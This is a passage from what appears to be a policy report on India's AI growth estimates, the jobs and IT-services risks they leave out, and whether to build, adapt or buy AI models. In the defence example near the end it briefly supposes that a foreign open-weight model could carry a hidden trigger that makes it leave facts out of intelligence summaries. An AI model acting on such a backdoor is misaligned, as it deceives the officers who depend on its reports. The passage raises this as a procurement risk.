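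### How NITI Aayog estimated AI's part

For the wider use of AI, NITI Aayog relied on a McKinsey model that covers about 850 occupations and more than 2,100 work activities in 16 sectors. The model estimates the share of work in each sector that machines could take over by 2035, given wages, the cost of the technology and how fast companies adopt it. It counts both software such as chatbots and robots such as welding machines as AI.

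The next step produces the gain in GDP. Suppose a bank has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output, and AI takes over the work of 15 of them. The model assumes that those 15 move to other jobs in banking and produce as much there as before. AI produces 15 units, the employees still produce 100, and output rises by 15%. If the 15 are a fifth less productive in their new jobs, the worst case the study allows, the gain is 12%. But if the 15 find no work, output stays at 100 and the gain in GDP is zero, although the bank saves on wages.

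Almost all of the $500–600 billion therefore depends on displaced workers finding equally productive jobs. If only half did, the figure would fall to about $250–300 billion. The bank also has to find customers for 15% more services. The study's closing pages include this caveat, that productivity gains turn into growth only if markets grow too.

The $500–600 billion also comes from the model's faster scenario, in which sectors adopt AI sooner than they otherwise would. NITI Aayog concedes that India has historically been slow to adopt AI. Rhodium Group found idle computing capacity in October 2026, which suggests that this had not changed much a year later. But AI models have improved a lot since the study came out, so its assumptions about what machines can do may be too cautious.

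The estimate for research and development has weaker support. NITI Aayog projected the revenue of 18 industries to 2035 and converted the increase into GDP. It then chose ten in which AI is the main driver, including semiconductors, medical devices, cloud services and defence, and estimated their contribution at $380–660 billion. It attributes $280–475 billion of this, almost three quarters, to AI itself, but the method section gives no reason for that fraction. Some of the growth in these industries would presumably happen anyway, and may already be part of the 5.7% path.

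The study's detailed examples also add up to only about 4% of what the research channel is supposed to deliver. It expects $5–8 billion from new drugs, and in 2035 another $1.5–2 billion from vehicle software and $4–6 billion from car parts.

AI Spectrum India criticised McKinsey's role in the study and pointed out that the Cabinet had not approved the study as policy. McKinsey supplied the adoption model, the estimate of AI's global value and much of the list of industries, and two of its partners sat on the expert council. It also advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits when governments and boards expect large gains. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, but NITI Aayog's name on the cover doesn't mean the estimate was independently checked.

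### Rival estimates on one scale

In autumn 2026, Indian newspapers reported estimates of AI's contribution ranging from $28 billion to $1.7 trillion. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

The most useful independent estimate is from Tom Orlik, chief economist of the research group Bloomberg Economics. He said in Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026) that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to India's annual growth. Adding the full 0.9 points to 5.7% growth for ten years would make GDP in 2035 almost $600 billion larger, compared with the projected $1.7 trillion. If the effect built up over the first five years, the gain would be closer to $470 billion.

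The Ayre Think Tank, founded by the entrepreneur Calvin Ayre, published a much lower estimate in its November comparison of Commonwealth countries. IANS's *AI could add $79 billion to India's economy in a decade* (2026) reports the think tank's central estimate as $79.1 billion after ten years, with a range from $39.6 billion to $118.7 billion. Like NITI Aayog's figure, this refers to annual GDP, not a total over the decade. The low, central and high estimates are in a ratio of almost exactly 1 to 2 to 3, as they would be if the think tank had taken 1, 2 and 3% of an economy of about $3.96 trillion. If it did, the estimate reflects a choice of round percentages more than a study of Indian industries.

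The IT services company Cognizant estimated a similar gain of $28 to $84 billion a year under realistic adoption, according to *AI adoption could add up to $84 billion annually to India’s GDP* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Employees in its survey said AI had made them 15% more productive on average. Such self-reports are weak evidence about GDP, since people who work faster don't necessarily produce more that someone will pay for.

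The draft DEPA handbook on sharing data for AI training claims the potential to "unlock $500 billion in AI-driven value for India's GDP by 2030", according to Business Standard. This could mean $500 billion of extra GDP in 2030 alone or a total over the years up to 2030. In the first case, the gain would be 10% of that year's GDP, and India would have to grow about two percentage points faster every year from 2025. In the second, it could mean gains of $50, $100, $150 and $200 billion in the four years from 2027, which is still optimistic but far less so. The figure is also for "AI-driven value" as a whole, so data sharing alone would not necessarily add $500 billion.

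Suryamurthy (2026), in *AI Set to Add Nearly $1 Trillion to India’s Economy by 2035*, reported that a parliamentary standing committee expected AI to add $450 to $500 billion in the near term and nearly $967 billion later. Both numbers had appeared in official Indian documents several years before, when the smaller one was a forecast for 2025. The committee seems to have reused that forecast with a later date. Its larger figure is little more than half the $1.7 trillion by 2035 that the press office had credited to AI a few months earlier.

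A reader could also confuse the projection with one in Jagran's *Free Trade Agreements और AI भारत के नए ग्रोथ इंजन*, a Hindi article from October 2026. Both have the same digits and year, but Jagran's projection is $170 billion, a tenth as much, and covers trade agreements as well as AI.

The table converts each estimate into extra growth per year, assuming a $3.8 trillion economy in 2025 that would otherwise grow 5.7% a year. The conversions are rough, and they treat the amount as a level in the final year where a source is unclear.

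| Estimate | Amount | What it covers | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITI Aayog, whole gap | $1.7 trillion in 2035 | All causes of faster growth | 2.3 points |
| NITI Aayog, AI's part | $1.1–1.4 trillion in 2035 | Three AI channels | 1.6–2.1 points |
| Parliamentary committee | $967 billion by 2035 | AI | 1.5 points |
| DEPA handbook | $500 billion by 2030 | AI, with data sharing | 2.0 points |
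| NITI Aayog, wider use only | $500–600 billion in 2035 | AI and robots at work | 0.8–0.9 points |
| Bloomberg Economics | None given | AI's effect on productivity | Up to 0.9 points |
| Jagran | Up to $170 billion by 2035 | AI and trade agreements | 0.3 points |
| Ayre Think Tank | $40–119 billion after ten years | AI | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Cognizant | $28–84 billion a year | AI under realistic adoption | About 0.1 points or less |

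Bloomberg Economics and NITI Aayog agree closely on what wider use of AI could do for the economy, though one gave a growth rate and the other a dollar amount. But NITI Aayog's full estimate for AI is about twice Orlik's maximum. The difference comes from new industries and technology services, where NITI Aayog's evidence is weakest.

NITI Aayog and the Ayre Think Tank genuinely disagree, because both figures are levels of GDP about ten years ahead and NITI Aayog's is at least 14 times as large. Neither source justifies its figure well enough to show which is right. A planner who needs one figure could reasonably use Orlik's 0.9 points as an optimistic case, but should also check whether a policy would still be worth its cost at 0.2 points.

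### What the projection leaves out about jobs and IT services

NITI Aayog expects AI to displace many people in clerical, routine and low-skilled work, and recommends retraining, portable benefits and trials of insurance against lost wages. But these job losses don't reduce the GDP estimate, because the model assumes that every displaced worker finds another job in the same sector. That assumption is hard to believe for a call-centre worker in Gurugram if every call centre is buying the same software.

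IT services are a bigger omission, because they are the Indian industry with the most to lose. The study counts them only as a gain, worth 15 to 20% of the gap, and leaves the analysis to another publication. Suppose an American insurer pays an Indian company $10 million a year to maintain its software, and AI cuts the work by 40%. If competition forces the price down by the same 40%, the Indian company earns $6 million. Its engineers are more productive, but the benefit goes to the insurer, and India's GDP falls by up to $4 million unless the company finds new business.

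The Press Information Bureau put the technology sector's revenue at more than $280 billion for 2025 and its workforce at 6 million. A 20% fall in that revenue would cost $56 billion a year, equal to most of the Ayre Think Tank's central estimate of what India would gain. Much of the lost revenue would also be lost GDP, because IT companies spend most of their money on Indian salaries.

In October 2025, a month after the growth study, NITI Aayog published a separate roadmap on jobs. It warned that employment in technology services could fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031 if the industry did not adapt, though with the right policies AI could create up to 4 million new jobs. In its note of 12 October, the press office cited the $1.7 trillion without this warning and said that AI "is creating new kinds of opportunities".

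IANS's *AI-driven adoption to support India's GDP growth through services sector* (2026) reported that India's services are among the most exposed to AI productivity gains of any emerging economy, and presented this as good news. These gains help a hospital chain that sells to Indian patients, because it can treat more of them, but they can leave an exporter paid by the hour with fewer hours to sell.

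### Whether the gains require Indian models

The largest channel in the study depends on the use of AI, not on who made it. The McKinsey model is based on whether a machine can do a task and whether it is cheaper than a person. A bank that checks loan applications with Claude counts the same as one that uses Sarvam's model. In its manufacturing chapter, NITI Aayog even proposes an online marketplace where both Indian and foreign developers would sell AI tools to factories.

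The provider's nationality makes some difference because GDP excludes imports. If a bank gains ₹100 of output by paying a foreign developer ₹10, India's GDP rises by ₹90. If the developer were Indian, most of the ₹10 would also stay in the country, and the rest would go to American chips. The ₹90 gain is the same in both cases, but it would disappear if the Indian model were too weak to do the job.

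The research channel depends more on Indian production because its ten industries include AI software, cloud services and semiconductors. But India would have to sell those products at a profit, which owning a language model does not guarantee.

NITI Aayog also recommends sovereign infrastructure. It says domestic investment would build resilience and warns that, without such infrastructure, Indian banks will keep facing delays in fitting AI to their old computer systems. These are reasonable arguments, but the study gives no separate dollar value for Indian models or Indian-owned data centres. An official who cites $1.7 trillion to justify building them is using a number that would be almost the same if every Indian company rented its AI from abroad, provided access was not interrupted.

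## Whether to build, adapt or buy

India has good reason to run its defence systems on models it controls, but little reason to make its software exporters do the same. The usual argument for favouring Indian models combines claims about data, access, harm, quality and cost, most of which hold only for some uses.

### The argument in five premises

Officials and developers tend to give the argument in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

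1. Using foreign models exposes Indian data.
2. A foreign company or government can withdraw access to them.
3. Exposure or withdrawal would do serious harm.
4. Indian or open-weight models are good enough to replace them.
5. The protection is worth its cost.

Therefore India should favour Indian models.

The argument requires either exposed data or the threat of withdrawal, plus all of premises 3, 4 and 5. For instance, if a department's data is badly exposed but no safer model can do the job, the argument gives it no reason to buy an Indian model. The department might do better without AI.

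A careful customer can already answer much of premise 1 with a business contract that forbids the provider from training on its data or keeping it. But such contracts may deserve less trust given what Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* They write that underground markets have begun selling prompts and answers stolen from companies that run AI models, reportedly for about $1,000 a terabyte. At that price, a dollar buys the text of roughly 8,000 forty-page files. The stolen data can include access tokens for code repositories and the internet addresses of banks' core systems. They also cite a report by the security company Dragos that raised concerns about providers failing to honour zero-retention settings.

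None of this depends on the provider being foreign. In Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned of "data exfiltration" whenever anyone uses a model on outside servers. For a bank, those include Sarvam's servers. Foreign ownership mainly adds the risk that another government will demand the data. The Indian state has already acted on that risk for its own files. A MeitY memorandum of 20 March 2026 in effect directs central and state governments to store non-classified data on government-owned or sovereign clouds, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Ecosystem Everything Everywhere All at Once*.

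The June withdrawal proved premise 2, so the remaining dispute is about the remedy. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, argues that India should use the size of its market as leverage and buy from several companies and countries. He writes that no AI company can ignore so many users. But a company that wants to keep its Indian customers still has to obey its own government. Yadav also reports that Saket Dandotia, whose startup Onetab.ai was directly affected by the June restriction, thinks diversification provides time but not independence. That time is still useful, because a firm with a second supplier can keep working while it arranges something more permanent.

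Premise 3 fails for a lot of ordinary work, such as drafting letters. Many small losses might still add up, because in a survey Yadav cites, 41% of Indian workers used AI almost every day, against 26% in China and 19% in the United States. The total would be much smaller if most of those workers could switch tools the same morning. The harm is serious when a service cannot stop for a day, or when a leaked file contains a secret that cannot be changed the way a password can.

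Premise 4 makes a fairly strong claim about open models and a weaker one about Indian models, which trail the best open ones. Sarvam's business supplies some evidence of this gap. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists the models available through Token Factory, Sarvam's hosting service: Sarvam 105B, two DeepSeek models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, two versions of GLM and Google's Gemma 4, all on GPUs in India. Sarvam says it processes more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone, so customers who could use Sarvam's model are evidently giving a great deal of work to a Chinese one. Price or speed may explain this as much as quality, and Sarvam's model could still be the better choice for a call centre in Odisha.

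The usual objection to premise 5 is that India cannot afford to compete. Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) compares the IndiaAI Mission's budget, about $1.2 billion over five years, with the $91 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on capital investment in 2025. At that rate, Alphabet spent the equivalent of the Mission's entire budget about every five days. This is a good argument against trying to build frontier models, but a weak one against training models of Sarvam's size, which cost far less.

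A better objection is that money spent on models can't be spent on other things. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite an analysis by ThePrint of 304 approvals for subsidised computing, up to 8 October. Builders of foundation models got 16 of the approvals and ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore committed, or 83%. Researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%, and some researchers got as little as ₹18. Training large models takes most of the computing power in any country, so the lopsided split doesn't prove waste. But India is short of people who can train such models, and the students who might learn to do it are getting almost none of the subsidy.

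### The step from open to Indian

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because premise 4 allows open-weight models from anywhere, including Chinese models run on Indian servers. The case for preferring an Indian model also needs the premise that India gains something by making the model itself.

Building its own models does give India experienced engineers, control over the next version and designs suited to Indian languages. But these benefits go to the whole country over many years, while a hospital that chooses a weaker model immediately gets worse summaries of patients' records. The benefits are therefore a better argument for the government to fund Indian models than for it to make hospitals use them.

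### Who wants what, and what they sell

Raghavan is the best-known advocate of building. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November, he warned that India was exporting data and importing intelligence, as it had once exported cotton and imported cloth, and could become a "digital colony". Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) also reports that Sarvam intends to use its planned trillion-weight model for work it says small models cannot do, such as coding and cybersecurity. *India Must Build Sovereign AI or Risk Becoming a 'Digital Colony'* (2026) reports that in February he had called for AI built from scratch without external dependencies.

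On the day of the Bengaluru speech, Sarvam announced that it had opened Token Factory, including its Chinese models, to developers. The founders said private investors had paid for all the chips behind the service. The service is consistent with Raghavan's position on data, since the models run in India, but it is harder to reconcile with his demand in February for no external dependencies. Sarvam, valued at $1.5 billion in April, profits if Indian customers accept either his argument about data or his argument about dependencies.

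Bernstein, a brokerage that sells research to investors but has no AI model to sell, reached a similar conclusion in June. It warned that Indian firms might have to work with systems "one or two generations" behind those in the United States and China, according to *India Must Build Its Own AI Models to Avoid Foreign Dependence* (2026), an IANS dispatch. Kanchwala, in *India Risks Permanent Dependence On Foreign AI Tools*, reports Bernstein's view that a country that builds only applications gives up control of the layer beneath them. But Indian models are also behind, so a firm that switched to one today would have the same handicap Bernstein warns about. Bernstein's advice makes more sense as a long-term investment. The brokerage suggests starting with specialised models for healthcare, industry and defence, where Indian organisations hold data that foreign developers lack.

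Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder and chairman of the IT company Infosys, wants India to become the world's "use-case capital". He argued in August that models, computing power and data centres would eventually become commodities and that the value would move to applications, as Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026) reported. Infosys would benefit from such a shift because it earns its money by building and running software for clients. Models a few months old are already close to being commodities, available from many sellers on similar terms, because several companies give away the weights, but the June order showed that the newest models were not. According to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), the order lent weight to Raghavan's side.

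The World Bank's advice to "adopt, adapt, and advance" is closer to Nilekani's position. It recommends that a country first use existing tools, then fit them to its own languages and institutions, and only later build frontier models. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says this order avoids expensive attempts to copy advanced AI too early. The Bank's economists see a danger in countries depending on the few companies that dominate AI, but also an opportunity, because countries can customise a finished model without spending billions of dollars to make one. To limit the dependence, the Bank wants national systems to work with several providers.

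The Bank does not rule out building. The director of its report, Gaurav Nayyar, named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries that had gone from adopting AI to advancing it, according to The National (2026). The Bank says the frontier is out of reach for "most" developing countries in the near term, but India, with twelve funded teams, is not typical. The Bank lends to governments and has no model to sell, but it finances the kind of public projects it recommends.

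In *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, Palit and Kaur (2026) of the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore propose a "hybrid, tiered approach". India would start with small and specialised models, open-source collaboration and public-private partnerships, and keep a large sovereign model as a long-term option. They warn that India has overcommitted to foundational technology before, citing Semiconductor Complex Limited, a state-owned chipmaker established in 1976 that failed to deliver the desired results. India spends only 0.6% of GDP on research and development, compared with China's 2.4%.

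One useful example of adapting is Singapore's Sea-Lion, a model for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers continued training existing models on regional text because starting from scratch would have cost too much. India could do the same for languages its own teams have not yet covered well. The government could use this approach to decide in what order to build up its abilities, but a ministry choosing a model this year would still need a rule for matching models to tasks.

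Nirupama Rao, a former foreign secretary with no evident commercial interest, has gone furthest in naming partners for India. In IANS's *India must build ‘strategic agency’ in AI, not just autonomy* (2026), she suggests France, Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries for research, manufacturing and efficient computing, and the Gulf states for capital and energy. Her proposal would reduce India's dependence on any one government, but none of these partners can yet supply substitutes for American chips or the most capable American models.

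These positions are closer than their slogans suggest, and they disagree mostly about what India should fund next. Raghavan sells access to foreign models, Nilekani wants AI designed around Indian languages and speech, and the Bank expects some countries to reach the frontier eventually.

### The charge of price dumping

In February, Rishi Bal, who runs the government-funded developer BharatGen, accused foreign companies of "price dumping" AI in India. If any other industry gave away a product that cost a trillion dollars to make, he said, "we would ban those imports". Padmanabhan (2026) reports in *‘Price dumping of AI into India’* that Bal fears free access will put Indian developers out of business before they can grow.

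Under Article VI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a company dumps a product when it exports it for less than its "normal value", usually the price of the same product in the company's home market. If there is no suitable home price, officials use the price in a third country, or the cost of production plus a reasonable profit. The importing country may then charge an extra duty, but only if it shows that the dumped imports are causing or threatening material injury to its own industry. The duty cannot exceed the difference between the normal value and the export price. The normal remedy is therefore a limited duty, and Bal is wrong that it is a ban.

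Anti-dumping law also applies only to goods. India's version, section 9A of the Customs Tariff Act of 1975, covers "articles" that a company exports to India. A chatbot is a service, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on services has no anti-dumping rules, so an Indian chatbot developer could not bring an anti-dumping case against ChatGPT even if every other condition were met.

As an economic comparison, the charge fits some offers better than others. The basic version of ChatGPT is also free in the United States, so its home and export prices are the same. The charge fits ChatGPT Go better, because OpenAI gave Indians a free year from November 2025 and began charging Americans $8 a month in January 2026. Bal's trillion-dollar figure also exaggerates the gap, because a developer spreads the cost of training over all its users worldwide, and an extra user in India adds only the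 cost of running the model.

Competition law comes closer to his complaint because it covers services. The Competition Act of 2002 forbids predatory pricing, which SCC Online breaks into three tests of whether a company is dominant, sells below cost, and intends to reduce competition or eliminate rivals. A free chatbot is below cost unless one counts the users' data, or their later subscriptions, as payment. Intent is harder to prove. Vengattil (2025), in *OpenAI & Google vie for Indian users with freebies*, says the offers are seen as a way to collect multilingual training data. CyberPeace's *The Hidden Cost of Free AI* adds the motive of winning users before Indian startups can catch up. Both are ordinary reasons to attract customers, though the second is closer to what the law forbids.

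Dominance would probably be the hardest test to meet, because several foreign companies are competing with one another by giving services away. Perplexity, an American search company, offered a plan worth ₹17,000 to about 360 million customers of the telecom company Airtel, and Google gave college students free premium access to Gemini, according to CIO&Leader's *The $5 AI war*. In 2017 Airtel itself complained to the Competition Commission of India about the free calls and data that Reliance Jio had offered when it entered the mobile market. The Commission dismissed the complaint, largely because Jio had less than 7% of subscribers and so was not dominant.

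The Commission is unlikely to act early. Its 2025 study of AI mentions that dominant firms could use algorithms for predatory pricing, according to ELP's *CCI publishes a market study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* (2025), but that is different from giving AI away. ProMarket criticises the study's preference for waiting until harm is proved as too slow for digital markets. In September 2026 the Commission's chair, Ravneet Kaur, warned that AI could worsen discriminatory pricing and market manipulation, according to OECD's *Indian Regulator Warns AI May Accelerate Anti-Competitive Practices in Digital Markets* (2026). A fine imposed after harm is proved would not revive an Indian chatbot company that had already closed.

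Bal's best argument is that an Indian company will struggle to charge for a consumer chatbot while better ones are free, which is true whether or not this is called "dumping". But Bal also admits that cheap foreign AI raises productivity and growth in the short term, so a ban would hurt millions of users to protect a few developers. His reasoning would also count against open-weight models, which the government wants Indians to use, because they are expensive to make and given away. The state could help Indian developers with less harm to everyone else by buying their services for work they do well.

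### The November proposal for critical sectors

The government may soon do some of that buying. In November, Business Standard cited unnamed officials who described a likely push for Indian models in critical sectors, possibly including a request to avoid foreign frontier models completely. They gave no date or legal instrument, but the government had already asked sectors such as defence to review how they could use models from the IndiaAI Mission.

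Under a preference for Indian models, an aerospace laboratory would try them first and could buy a foreign one if none passed its tests. A ban on foreign models would force the laboratory to use the best Indian model even if that model could not do the job.

Either rule needs a definition of "critical". The control room of a state electricity company is clearly critical, but the office that answers its billing complaints probably isn't. A rule that named tasks would work better than one that named whole departments, because most departments do both critical and non-critical work.

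The government would also have to decide what makes a model Indian. Sarvam and Fractal have both released models built on foreign ones. India's Make in India procurement order, first issued in 2017, favours suppliers that add at least half of a product's value in the country. Officials could start from that threshold, but it doesn't show who can switch a model off or read its data, which the armed forces would need to know.

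Departments would then need models to choose from. The Mission has approved 20 models from 12 developers. Several, including Gnani, Fractal and Tech Mahindra, plan to release theirs over 12 to 15 months, so some may not be out until early 2028. Officials are also talking to the developers about expanding what the existing models can do, which suggests the models don't yet cover everything the critical sectors need. A complete ban in 2027 would leave those sectors with few alternatives.

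Enforcement would start with an inventory of the foreign AI in use, because many departments already have it inside ordinary office software and may not know which features send data to it. The central government would also have to persuade the states, which buy much of their own software and run their own police forces and most electricity distribution companies. Shared tests with published results for each task would help more than an instruction, because state officials could see whether the Indian model was good enough.

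### A defence network, a crop-advice line and a software exporter

The table applies the premises to three imaginary users.

| Question | Army intelligence network | Crop-advice line | Software exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would exposed data matter? | It could cost lives | Little for most questions | It could lose the firm a client |
| How bad is a sudden cut-off? | Worst in a crisis, when one is most likely | Bad in a pest outbreak | Manageable with a fallback |
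| Are Indian or open models good enough? | For some tasks, after testing | Yes, with good local data | Often not for the hardest work |
| Is protection worth the cost? | Yes | Yes, because it is cheap | Only as a backup |
| Sensible choice | Build or adapt, on sealed Indian servers | Adapt small models | Buy the best, and keep an open model ready |

Suppose an army headquarters wants a model to summarise intelligence reports. It cannot use a foreign API, because even the questions would reveal what its officers were worried about. A foreign open-weight model on a sealed network would solve that problem, but it might contain a hidden trigger that makes it leave out certain facts. An Indian model has an advantage if the contract lets the army question the developers and inspect the training data. The advantage shrinks if the developers trained it partly on text generated by foreign models,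 as Sarvam did.

The army could also lose lives if a weak model missed a line about troop movements on page 80 of a report. A sensible rule would let the headquarters use a foreign open-weight model that did better in the army's own tests, provided an officer checked the original reports before acting.

A crop-advice line needs much less protection. The Takshashila Institution describes a possible version in which a farmer photographs a damaged leaf and a specialised model trained on local crops, soils and diseases identifies the pest. A small language model then explains the remedy in the farmer's own language, by voice if she prefers. The language model doesn't need to know much about pests, and its fluency in a language such as Marathi matters more than who made it.

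The language part is also cheap. Suppose ten million farmers each ask fifty questions a year, and each question takes 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. At Sarvam's introductory prices, the text processing would cost about ₹88 lakh (₹8.8 million) a year, less than one rupee per farmer. Speech and photographs would cost more. Collecting the data is harder because in many cases, as Takshashila Institution points out, nobody has yet built the datasets. An agriculture ministry with limited money would help farmers more by paying for a million labelled photographs of diseased leaves than by insisting on an Indian language model.

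The software exporter is in nearly the opposite position. It writes code for an American insurer, competes with firms that use the newest models, and handles data that an American company already holds. The insurer may also specify which AI tools the exporter can use. Suppose the best American model makes the exporter's engineers 30% more productive, and the best open model 20%. If the exporter buys the American model but loses access to it for three weeks every year and uses the open one during that time, its average productivity gain falls by about 0.6 percentage points (10 points for 3 weeks out of 52). Using the open model all year to avoid that risk would lower the gain by the full 10 points.

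This only works if the fallback is ready, so the exporter must test its tools on both models and keep a server or an Indian hosting contract available. The modest extra work and expense are worthwhile because the exporter can use the better model the rest of the time.

The November proposal would not apply to this exporter's American work. But many large Indian IT companies also maintain systems for ministries and state-owned firms, and an engineer who moves between the two kinds of client would need different AI tools for each.
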